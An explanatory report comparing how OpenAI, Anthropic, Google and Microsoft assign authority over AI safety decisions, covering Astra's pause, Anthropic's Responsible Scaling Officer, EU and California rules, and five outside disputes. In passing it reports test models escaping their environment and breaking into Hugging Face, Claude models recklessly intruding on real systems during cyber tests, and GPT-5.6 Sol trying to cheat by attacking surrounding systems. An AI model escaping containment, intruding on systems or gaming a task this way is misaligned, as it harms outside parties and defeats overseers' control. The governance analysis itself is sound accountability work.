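| Access to the board | The board's committee can require reports from leadership; a right for the head to contact it independently is not stated |

OpenAI is clearer than Google about who makes the final decision. If a release goes badly, outsiders know that Altman or someone he chose was responsible. But it is also clear that the safety staff only advise. Any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework through the company's policy on raising concerns, but this is less useful when the chief executive follows the rules and makes a bad decision than when somebody breaks them.

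### Who stopped Astra?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which had not been involved in the break-in. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

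OpenAI described every step that followed as something "we" did. The table compares the steps with the roles in the 2025 framework.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Whose role it was under the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Around early August | Two-week pause in some reinforcement learning | Chief executive or designee |
| August 6–7 | Finding on Astra; pause in Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules | Safety Advisory Group for the finding, chief executive or designee for the pause |
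| By August 18 | Largest planned training run on hold | Chief executive or designee |
| August 28 | Large run restarted | Chief executive or designee |
| September 1 | Astra declared Critical, and its safeguards sufficient for release | Safety Advisory Group to assess, chief executive or designee to decide |

Nobody outside the company knows whether these people actually made the decisions. OpenAI has not said who ordered the pause, what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, or whether the board's committee took part.

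The finding on Astra may not have caused the two-week pause. On August 18, OpenAI wrote about the pause as though it were over. If it lasted a full two weeks, it began by August 4, before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) later said that the pause came after the Hugging Face incident and was meant to make training more secure. The framework's Critical threshold probably had more to do with the later, tighter restrictions on Astra than with the pause.

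OpenAI had never before paused any part of development over safety, and it said its new security measures had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company also told the US government that it planned to delay Astra. A White House official described this as voluntary in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

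It is debatable whether OpenAI did everything it had promised. For a model at the Critical threshold, the framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI stopped only part of the work on Astra and continued training on a smaller scale. It could argue that Astra's status was still uncertain, or that the stricter security rules served as the Critical standard. But the framework gives detailed examples of safeguards only for High models, and without a published Critical standard, outsiders can't check whether the restart on August 28 met it.

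OpenAI gave more evidence for its decision to release the model. In tests of whether the models could be tricked into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, each model had a very hard hacking task and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this 56% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI also planned to give Astra's most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers at first, and later to more people who defend computer systems. It has since released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

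These results suggest that Astra was safer than its predecessor, but they don't determine how safe a model needs to be. Astra still complied with 8.5% of the forbidden requests in the first test, and a more capable model can do more damage each time it complies. Other safeguards, such as monitoring, might catch those cases. Somebody had to decide that the model and its safeguards were good enough together, and a head of preparedness would want a say in that decision most of all.

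The clearest right to stop work at OpenAI now belongs to staff on call. An automated system monitors major training runs and tests, and alerts the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This resembles Birch's rule, because the work stops if people can't agree. OpenAI also commits resources to it, since the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. The safety board that OpenAI once shared with Microsoft had no such mechanism to enforce its right of approval. But the on-call teams can stop only a particular run, and the rule gives them no say in whether to release the model.

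In August, OpenAI held back its own models just after Scandinaro had left as head of preparedness, which weakens the idea that the company needs someone in that post to show restraint. The earlier preparedness work may still have helped. Staff had a written definition of Critical to compare Astra with, so they didn't have to begin by arguing about what would count as too dangerous.

But OpenAI's leaders had their own reasons to be careful. Its models had just attacked another company, and it was preparing to sell shares. Nothing in the public record suggests that the leaders opposed the pause. The August pause therefore shows that OpenAI can stop when its leaders agree to, which Alder could also do, but not what would happen if the safety staff wanted to stop and Altman didn't.

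### A dispute about pace

David Robinson, who had worked on the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned that autumn after three and a half years at the company. He argued in an essay for The Atlantic on October 3 that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI moves too quickly from one launch to the next to take enough care. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that he had led transparency work on the safety team and wanted AI companies to be as rigorous as nuclear power plants.

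OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Its August changes support that, but they don't address Robinson's point about speed, since a company can add safeguards and still launch too often to use them well. Robinson is one former employee, and others who worked on the same launches may disagree. But he saw how the process worked across many releases, and he published his criticism after the pause.

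If he is right, giving the head of preparedness a veto would solve only part of the problem, because the officer would still depend on tests that staff had to finish before the next launch.

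## How much power does Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer have?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves the company's main risk assessments jointly with the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Taken literally, this rule lets the officer block a plan by refusing to approve it. But Anthropic's policy doesn't cover what happens if the two disagree, or who can replace the officer. Both people known to have held the post were co-founders who also had senior technical jobs.

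### Six duties and two co-founders

The post dates from September 2023, when Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, appears to be the latest. It gives the officer six duties:

- propose updates to the policy
- approve "relevant" decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments
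- check that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, are consistent with the policy
- oversee how the company carries out the policy, including whether it allocates enough resources
- receive and deal with reports of possible breaches
- decide how to interpret and apply the policy in unclear cases

The power to approve decisions is the most important, but the power to interpret the policy could matter almost as much. For instance, a new model needs its own published risk analysis if it is "significantly more capable" than models Anthropic has already analyzed, and someone has to decide what counts as significant. The duty to oversee resources is weaker than it sounds because it doesn't give the officer a budget.

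Sam McCandlish, then the chief technology officer, was Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Officer. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, succeeded him in October 2024 and is the last person Anthropic is known to have named to the post. The July 2026 policy refers to the officer only by title.

A chief executive would find it harder to ignore a co-founder than a hired manager. Kaplan and McCandlish also belong to the company through which Anthropic's seven co-founders control most shareholder votes, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). But a chief science officer has a conflict of interest, because he is partly responsible for the research that the safety policy might delay. OpenAI's vice president of research and safety has a similar conflict.

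The officer may also have a lot of money at stake. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), each co-founder owns about 240 million shares, or about 1.4% of Anthropic, judging by other figures in the article. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, which weakens but doesn't remove the personal incentive to launch quickly.

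### How a Risk Report gets approved

A Risk Report is Anthropic's account of the dangers its models pose and of why it believes the benefits justify them. The company publishes one every three to six months. Under the policy, each report goes through these steps:

1. Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Other staff look for weak methods, gaps and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks outside experts for comments too.
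3. The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the officer. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any plans that depend on it can go ahead.
4. After approving the report, they promptly send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the directors. They include their decision and the internal criticism.

The board and the Trust normally learn of the decision only after the chief executive and the officer have made it. But both must explicitly approve the report if a "marginal risk analysis", which considers how much danger a model would add given what other companies are doing, plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead. For example, the specialists might conclude that a new model could help amateurs make a biological weapon, and that the safeguards leave a high risk. The report might still favor release because two competitors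 already sell equally dangerous models, so Anthropic's would add little to the danger.

An extra check makes sense here, but the policy doesn't specify who decides whether the argument played a major role. If the chief executive and the officer decide, they could avoid a vote by the board and the Trust by writing a case that puts more weight on the safeguards. An officer who wanted a vote could insist on one by using the power to interpret the policy.

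The four steps apply to Risk Reports, but Anthropic doesn't issue one with every new model. Between reports, it publishes a shorter analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. For a model that staff use only inside the company, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The policy doesn't specify who approves these analyses. The officer's duty to approve "relevant" decisions should cover the most important releases, but the policy doesn't define "relevant".

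### What if the two disagree?

If Amodei, the chief executive, wants to release a model but the officer thinks the risk assessment is inadequate, the release should wait, because the policy requires both to approve the report. This would be a strong right, since the policy names nobody who can overrule the officer. It also names nobody who can overrule Amodei at this step, so either of them could hold up a plan.

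The policy doesn't provide a way to break the deadlock. It describes the officer as "a designated member of staff" without specifying who appoints or can remove the officer. If Amodei can do both, the officer's power depends on how much trouble a removal would cause. Removing a co-founder from the post during an argument over safety would probably cause a lot of trouble.

Anthropic's board also would not automatically hear of the dispute, whereas Birch's board would if the chief executive overruled the officer. Anthropic's policy requires that the board be notified after the chief executive and the officer approve a Risk Report, but not after one of them refuses. The directors might still learn of a long dispute, because Anthropic regularly briefs the Trust on its plans for Risk Reports and at least 200 employees receive the final, unredacted version.

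Joint approval also doesn't protect against a mistake that both people make. Amodei and Kaplan founded the company together and may share many assumptions about how dangerous its models are. The internal criticism helps here by showing directors what other staff thought, although the release may have gone ahead by then.

### Reporting a breach

Employees who think Anthropic has broken its policy can report it anonymously or under their own names. They can choose who receives the report. The options must include the officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. In May 2025, under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, anonymous reports went to the officer.

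Anthropic promises to investigate each report, keep a record of its findings and protect the person who made it from retaliation. The board receives an update every quarter, including on reports that proved unfounded. If Anthropic confirms a breach involving a serious safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may tell the public.

When a report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. This is a useful protection, but the policy doesn't require that member to be independent of management, and Amodei is on the board. The policy also has no special procedure for a report about the chief executive.

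Anthropic also won't use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. About once a year, it commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. The reviewers don't assess whether its decisions were wise, so Anthropic could pass the review after a reckless launch if it had followed those procedures.

### The Trust and its directors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. Anthropic thought this legal form let directors consider the public but did not make them answerable to it. In 2023 it therefore set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company.

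The Trust holds a single special share. This share lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who advised Anthropic on the arrangement, describes this as a power the Trust would gain over time. By October 2026 the Trust controlled four of the seven board seats.

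It had filled only three of them, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The other three directors were Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and a representative of the investors. Under the company's charter at the time, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If the officer had appealed to that board and it had split evenly, Amodei might have decided the dispute himself. The post predates the public offering, and loops expected the charter to change, so the rule may no longer apply.

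Accounts differ on whether the Trust can stop a particular decision. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that it can block major decisions. But Popular AI points out that, under the stock-market filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Both could be right, since the charter entitled the Trust to advance notice of some actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, and loops suggests that the trustees could then act through their directors. Under the safety policy, the Trust can also directly refuse a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk. Since April 2026, it has been able to demand an outside review of any Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the reviewers.

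The trustees would probably need help to judge a technical dispute. Lichtenberg lists four in October 2026, with one seat empty:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security

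None of the trustees on Lichtenberg's list is known mainly for work on AI safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its membership also changes. Two founding trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, had left by the time Anthropic announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who isn't on the list. Trustees who aren't specialists may rely heavily on the officer to explain what a test result means. That would give the officer considerable influence, provided the officer can speak to them without the chief executive.

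Even a board with the legal power to act may be unable to use it. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Four days later Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. Directors whom the Trust appoints could face the same pressure if they sided with the officer against Amodei.

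### What shareholders can change

Before the public offering, the main worry was that investors could abolish the Trust. In June, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper arguing that a supermajority of them could. In early October, loops found no such power in the company's charter and presumed it was in the trust agreement, which was then private. Later that month, Anthropic published the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits to its filing, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

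Since the offering in November, ordinary shareholders have had very little power. The co-founders' company holds one share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. If a majority of the co-founders can't agree on how to vote the share, its votes follow those of public shareholders. The share lapses if the company that holds it has fewer than three co-founders for 90 days.

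The founders can't outvote the Trust on its own directors, but Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Employees receive a special class of stock that lets them vote only on certain matters, and Rijo reports that they lose this stock if they join a competitor. If Mowshowitz is right, the Trust is fairly safe from outside investors who want faster profits, but less safe from Anthropic's own leaders and staff.

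The same people control the safety policy. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them. The board must consult the Trust first but doesn't need its consent. A majority of directors could therefore approve a change that weakened or abolished the officer's post. The trustees could respond by replacing the directors they had elected. Anthropic explains the Trust and the founders' share to investors at some length on the cover page of the filing but doesn't mention the Responsible Scaling Officer there.

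### Anthropic on the five tests

"Not stated" in this table means that the answer is missing from version 3.4 of the policy.

| Test | Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | Not stated |
| Reporting line | Not stated |
| Decision right | Approves Risk Reports, and plans that depend on them, jointly with the chief executive; no rule for disagreements |
| Resources | Oversees whether the policy gets enough resources; the officer's own budget, staff and computing power are not stated |
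| Access to the board | Sends approved Risk Reports to the board and the Trust together with the chief executive; a right to contact either one independently is not stated |

### Stricter safeguards in May 2025

Anthropic's policy visibly affected a release in May 2025, when the company launched Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections called ASL-3. These included filters to stop the model from helping with chemical and biological weapons, and better security against its theft. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need these protections, but it could no longer rule this out.

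Eight days before the launch, Anthropic had made the security part of that standard easier to meet. Version 2.2 of the policy no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. Anthropic argued that few employees could do this, and that people were more likely to misuse the model by getting around its filters. This may be correct, but the company relaxed the rule just before it had to comply.

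Under the rules at the time, the chief executive and the officer were jointly responsible for deciding on safeguards and proposing changes to the policy. Kaplan was therefore probably involved in both the stricter protections and the relaxed rule. His part can't be separated from Amodei's, so the episode is better evidence of the policy's influence than of the officer's.

### The end of the promise to pause

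In its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that unconditional promise. It now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". It still promises to delay if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, or if it has strong evidence that all its closest competitors have contained the risks of theirs and it has not yet done the same. In other cases,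 it promises to "strongly consider" pausing.

Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The new version added Risk Reports and public safety goals, but critics focus on what it removed. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* compares the original promise to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer toward the sirens. It also cites a longtime critic who says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast." Mowshowitz argues that the stock-market filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

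The argument about competitors has some merit, since a long pause by one company could achieve little. But even the least careful company could make the same argument. A short pause may also be less damaging than Anthropic fears, since OpenAI halted part of its training in August 2026 and still released Astra. And a promise to pause is most useful when competition discourages pausing, but the new policy lets Anthropic continue in exactly those conditions.

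Kaplan supported the change in public, telling Time magazine that Anthropic didn't think it would help anyone if the company stopped training models. So the person responsible for carrying out the promise was one of the people who argued for dropping it. He may have been right, and an officer who understands the policy well should be able to say when it isn't working. But the rewrite left future officers in a weaker position. An officer who wanted to stop a release could once point to missing safeguards and a promise to pause. Now the officer usually has to persuade the chief executive that the risks outweigh the benefits, or refuse to approve the Risk Report, with uncertain results.

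### Mythos and the summer incidents

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. This restriction was costly because Anthropic sells access to its models, although the selected organizations could still become paying customers.

Anthropic's safety policy doesn't seem to have required the company to restrict Mythos. The policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems that might sabotage the people relying on them, and for automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Anthropic's leaders could therefore restrict Mythos without the officer having to block anything. The officer may have argued for the restriction, but the public record doesn't show who first proposed it or whether anyone objected. If the chief executive preferred a general release for the next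 model with dangerous hacking skills, the officer would have no cyber threshold to cite.

The policy was also poorly suited to the accidents that Anthropic disclosed between July 30 and September 9, 2026. In four cases, Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described the tests as simulations, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly and had discounted evidence that the systems were real.

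A right to approve Risk Reports wouldn't have prevented this, because configuration errors aren't submitted for approval. The policy could help afterward, since staff could report a suspected breach and Anthropic would have to describe any important departure from its stated safeguards in the next Risk Report. It is unclear what the officer did in response to the incidents. To stop a test that is going wrong, an officer would need people watching it with the authority to shut it down at once, and the policy provides neither the people nor that authority.

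## How do the four AI companies compare, and did these posts matter when outsiders made demands?

On paper, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has the strongest decision right at the four companies. The law now calls for companies to assign responsibility for AI risk, but it doesn't give that person the power to stop a release. In five disputes between these companies and outsiders in 2025 and 2026, no public evidence suggests that a responsibility executive changed the outcome, though such influence could easily stay private.

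### The four companies side by side

The table is based on company documents and announcements from February to October 2026. "Not disclosed" means the answer is missing from what the company has published about how it governs AI.

| Test | Microsoft | Google and Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post or body | Chief responsible AI officer | Several councils and a launch forum | Head of preparedness (possibly vacant) and Safety Advisory Group | Responsible Scaling Officer |
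| Appointment and removal | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed for the head; leadership appoints the group | Not disclosed |
| Reporting line | Office is in the Trusted Technology Group; her own manager not disclosed | Not disclosed | Leaders for each risk report to the head of safety | Not disclosed |
| Decision right | Reviews; Executive Officers decide on the most advanced models | Forum approves model releases; safety councils advise | Group recommends; chief executive or designee decides; board can reverse | Approves Risk Reports jointly with the chief executive |
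| Resources | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Oversees whether the policy gets enough; own resources not disclosed |
| Access to the board | Regular meetings with a committee | Some directors sit on one council | Board committee can demand reports from leadership | Sends approved reports together with the chief executive |

The companies differ most in what happens when safety staff object to a release. Only Anthropic's rules let a responsibility executive hold up a release by refusing approval, and this applies only if the release depends on a Risk Report. At OpenAI and Microsoft, executives can overrule safety staff. At Google, the outcome depends on who sits on the launch forum, which is undisclosed.

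The rules at OpenAI and Anthropic make the chief executive a decision-maker, so outsiders also know whom to hold responsible afterward, which they don't at Microsoft or Google.

Anthropic's lead could shrink if a hired successor replaced its co-founders, because that person would have the same written right but less standing. The right also covers only a narrow set of catastrophic risks. Microsoft's office, which reviews everyday products, is more likely to catch a chatbot giving people bad medical advice.

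None of the four companies discloses who can dismiss its officer, or how much staff and computing power the officer has. None describes a right for the officer to go to the board alone. Such protections may exist in contracts or internal rules, but if they are private, a chief executive could remove them without anyone outside noticing.

### What European rules ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is an optional way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and they can use other means instead, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). All four companies signed the code in 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since August 2, 2026.

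The code's safety chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, divides responsibility for severe risks into four roles:

- **Oversight:** a board committee or another independent body watches over the whole process.
- **Ownership:** the executives who run research or products manage the risks of what they build.
- **Support and monitoring:** at least one other top executive, such as a chief risk officer, checks that work and is responsible for risk assessments.
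- **Assurance:** someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board whether the system is adequate.

A company that assigns all four roles this way is presumed to have met the requirement for clear responsibilities, but it can choose another arrangement.

The third role is the closest to a responsibility executive, and the person who holds it must not also run research or product development. That seems to exclude Jared Kaplan at Anthropic and Mia Glaese at OpenAI, who fit the ownership role better because they help run research. Natasha Crampton at Microsoft doesn't run a product, but she may not be senior enough, since the role is for a member of the company's executive management. The companies may have given the role to other people.

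The code also requires a company's management bodies to monitor whether the people in these roles get appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. If regulators enforce this, it could help an officer whose team has to borrow computing time. But "appropriate" is open to dispute, and the company is the first to judge what qualifies.

The code doesn't give the monitoring executive a right to block anything. The company promises to proceed only if it judges a model's risks acceptable, and it chooses who makes that judgment. The code also doesn't specify who can dismiss the executive. It lists not retaliating against people who report risks to the authorities as one example of a healthy risk culture. American banking law went further by setting risk officers' reporting lines, but this produced no measurable fall in risk.

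The code may help regulators more than it helps officers. Before or soon after releasing a model, a company must send the EU's AI Office a report that includes how it decided to proceed. The public gets a summary at most. The AI Office could therefore learn who at Google accepted the risk of a new Gemini model, while the public would not.

### What California's SB 53 asks for

California's *SB 53* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. Most of its duties apply only to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Companies rarely publish how much computing they use for training. In late January, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both conditions, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

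A company that meets both conditions must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, the "internal governance practices" that ensure it follows its own procedures. It doesn't have to name an officer or say who decides on a release. But it must comply with the framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

This could turn a company's own rule into a legal duty. If Anthropic included joint approval in the framework it publishes under the law, releasing a model without the officer's approval could be a violation. Google's promise that "the appropriate governance function" will decide would be much harder to violate. The law therefore gives companies some reason to be vague, because the attorney general can more easily enforce an officer's right when it is clearly stated. A company can also change its framework, as long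 as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company it covers.

The whistleblower rules do more for safety staff personally. They protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, a description that nearly fits a responsible AI executive's team. Such an employee can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior, and the company may not retaliate. If the employee shows that the report contributed to retaliation such as a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

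A warning to the chief executive might therefore count as a protected report and give the officer some protection against removal. Covered employees can also report anonymously inside the company, and officers and directors, except those accused, must receive these reports at least once a quarter. This gives employees limited access to the board, but it is too slow for an officer who objects to a launch ten days away.

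The protection also covers only catastrophic risks, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It would not protect the officer at the imaginary company Alder, whose product leaked private documents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) is also critical, but credits the law with protecting internal reports and making companies tell staff their rights.

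New York initially came closer to requiring an officer. Its original law, signed in December 2025, made large developers designate senior compliance staff, protected employees who raised concerns, and banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments in March 2026 removed all three provisions, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law takes effect in January 2027 and, like California's, requires a company to describe its internal governance.

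California may give outsiders more power over the companies. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations in November for state safety standards, mandatory independent testing and authority to order an emergency shutdown. These are not yet law, but if the legislature adopts them, a safety officer could warn colleagues that an outside tester or the state might stop the product, much as a bank's risk officer can point to the regulator.

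### Five demands from outside

The first four demands in this table came from critics who wanted more restraint. The last came from a government that wanted less.

| Demand | Outcome | Who announced it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's technology for surveillance (2025) | Microsoft cut off some services in September 2025 | Brad Smith, vice chair and president |
| Explain the late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro (June to August 2025) | No known concession; Google had published the report in April | Nobody |
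| Keep OpenAI under its nonprofit's control (until May 2025) | The nonprofit kept control | Bret Taylor, board chair |
| Stop the race to build more powerful AI (hunger strikes, September 2025) | No concession | Nobody |
| Allow "any lawful use" of Claude by the US military (February 2026) | Anthropic refused | Dario Amodei, chief executive |

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

By May 2025, employees and members of the public had complained that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's Azure cloud service and AI to target civilians in Gaza. Microsoft (2025) reviewed the complaints, interviewed dozens of employees and hired an outside firm. It reported finding no evidence that its technology had harmed people or that Israel's defense ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service.

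On August 6, The Guardian reported that a military unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls collected through mass surveillance. Nine days later, Microsoft announced a second review with the law firm Covington & Burling. On September 25, Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) told employees that the company doesn't provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. He also thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get without looking at its customer's data.

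Staff had protested before the first review, which led to no restrictions, so protest alone was not enough. The second review had new evidence from the newspaper. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, also credits journalism and the legal review over staff criticism. It adds that storing the data on servers in Europe exposed Microsoft to EU privacy law. Protest may still have made it harder for the company to clear itself a second time. Arab News' *Microsoft to tighten human rights controls* (2026) reports that the campaign group No Azure for Apartheid protested repeatedly. Amnesty International published a briefing a week before the decision, too late to have prompted the review.

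Neither Smith's message nor the company's final account mentions Crampton or her office, and lawyers directed both reviews. A veto over product launches would not have helped her much, because Microsoft doesn't inspect what customers store on Azure. IHRB also reports that Microsoft executives came to suspect staff in Israel had withheld information from the first review.

The affair gave new work to the Trusted Technology Group, which contains her office. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the group now runs a channel where employees can report, anonymously if they wish, that the company's technology is being developed or used in ways that violate its policies. Microsoft is also tightening the checks it makes before signing national security contracts. Outside pressure strengthened the responsibility function in this case, but nobody has shown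 that the function made the company give in.

The concession was limited. Microsoft still sells other services to the ministry. Unnamed Israeli military officials told local media that the unit had backed up its data before losing access, according to Lawfare, a legal news site. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* points out that the investigation never examined the data. But Microsoft later made more disruptive changes. IHRB reports that the general manager of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary and other senior staff left, and that the subsidiary now reports to Microsoft France.

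### Google's late safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. On April 9, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described this as an apparent breach of promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. Google published a short report about a week later and a fuller one at the end of April.

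The activist group PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office in late June. On August 29 the group published a letter from 60 British lawmakers, who called the model's release a dangerous precedent and asked Google to clarify its commitment, according to TIME. PauseAI UK's *Dear Sir Demis* (2025) accused the company of failing to honor the safety commitments it had signed at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Its signatories also asked who had tested the model and whether the UK's AI Security Institute was among the testers.

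Google published the report before the protest and the letter, so neither can explain why it did so. Press coverage is a better explanation, though Google may have always meant to publish and just been slow. The letter was addressed to Demis Hassabis, then the division's chief executive. There is no public record of what the safety councils or Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, did about the delay or the letter. Within a month of the letter, Google published the version of its safety framework that no longer named the councils.

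The law, SB 53, has since done more than the letter did. It requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments by the time they release a new model, so a delay like the one in 2025 could now lead to a penalty.

### OpenAI's nonprofit and the hunger strikes

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which its nonprofit would no longer control the business. Former employees, academics and charities asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene, and Elon Musk, a co-founder, was already suing the company. On May 5, 2025, Taylor announced that the nonprofit would keep control. He said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general.

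Pressure from the two attorneys general is the most likely explanation, because they had legal power over what OpenAI did with a charity's assets. Press attention and Musk's lawsuit added to that pressure. The head of preparedness had no formal say over the company's structure, and the post was empty or about to be. When the attorneys general accepted the final structure that October, their conditions preserved the power to halt a release, which belonged to the board's safety committee and not to a safety executive.

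The hunger strikers had no such ally. Guido Reichstadter stopped eating outside Anthropic's San Francisco office on September 2, 2025, and called on the company to stop racing to build more powerful AI. A few days later Michaël Trazzi began a strike outside Google DeepMind in London, where Denys Sheremet joined him. They wanted Hassabis to say publicly that the company would stop developing more advanced models if its competitors did too. Trazzi and Sheremet ended their strikes within weeks, Reichstadter stopped after about a month, and neither company agreed to the demands.

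Stopping would have meant giving up Anthropic's main business, which explains its refusal well enough. A loss of that kind explains Google's refusal less well, because Trazzi and Sheremet had asked only for a conditional promise. Neither company made a concession in response to press coverage. Nobody has said that the Responsible Scaling Officer or any of Google's safety councils argued for a different answer.

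### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-documented case from 2026 involves Anthropic's $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense. In February, the department demanded terms that would allow "any lawful use" of Claude, which Anthropic believed would permit fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. According to IHRB, Amodei refused, and the government then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which in effect barred it from military contracts. The company sued, and a federal court temporarily blocked the designation.

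This was expensive, so cost alone didn't decide it. Amodei's convictions, staff opinion and the company's reputation with other customers could all have influenced the decision. Nothing public shows what the Responsible Scaling Officer did. The officer must check that major contracts are consistent with the safety policy, but that policy has no threshold for surveillance or for weapons that choose their own targets.

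Anthropic's restrictions also had limits, and like Microsoft, the company could not fully see what its customer was doing. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) describes press reports linking Claude to a strike on a girls' school in Iran that killed about 120 people. Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used Claude, but that even such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines, because a human made the final decision.

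### How much five cases can show

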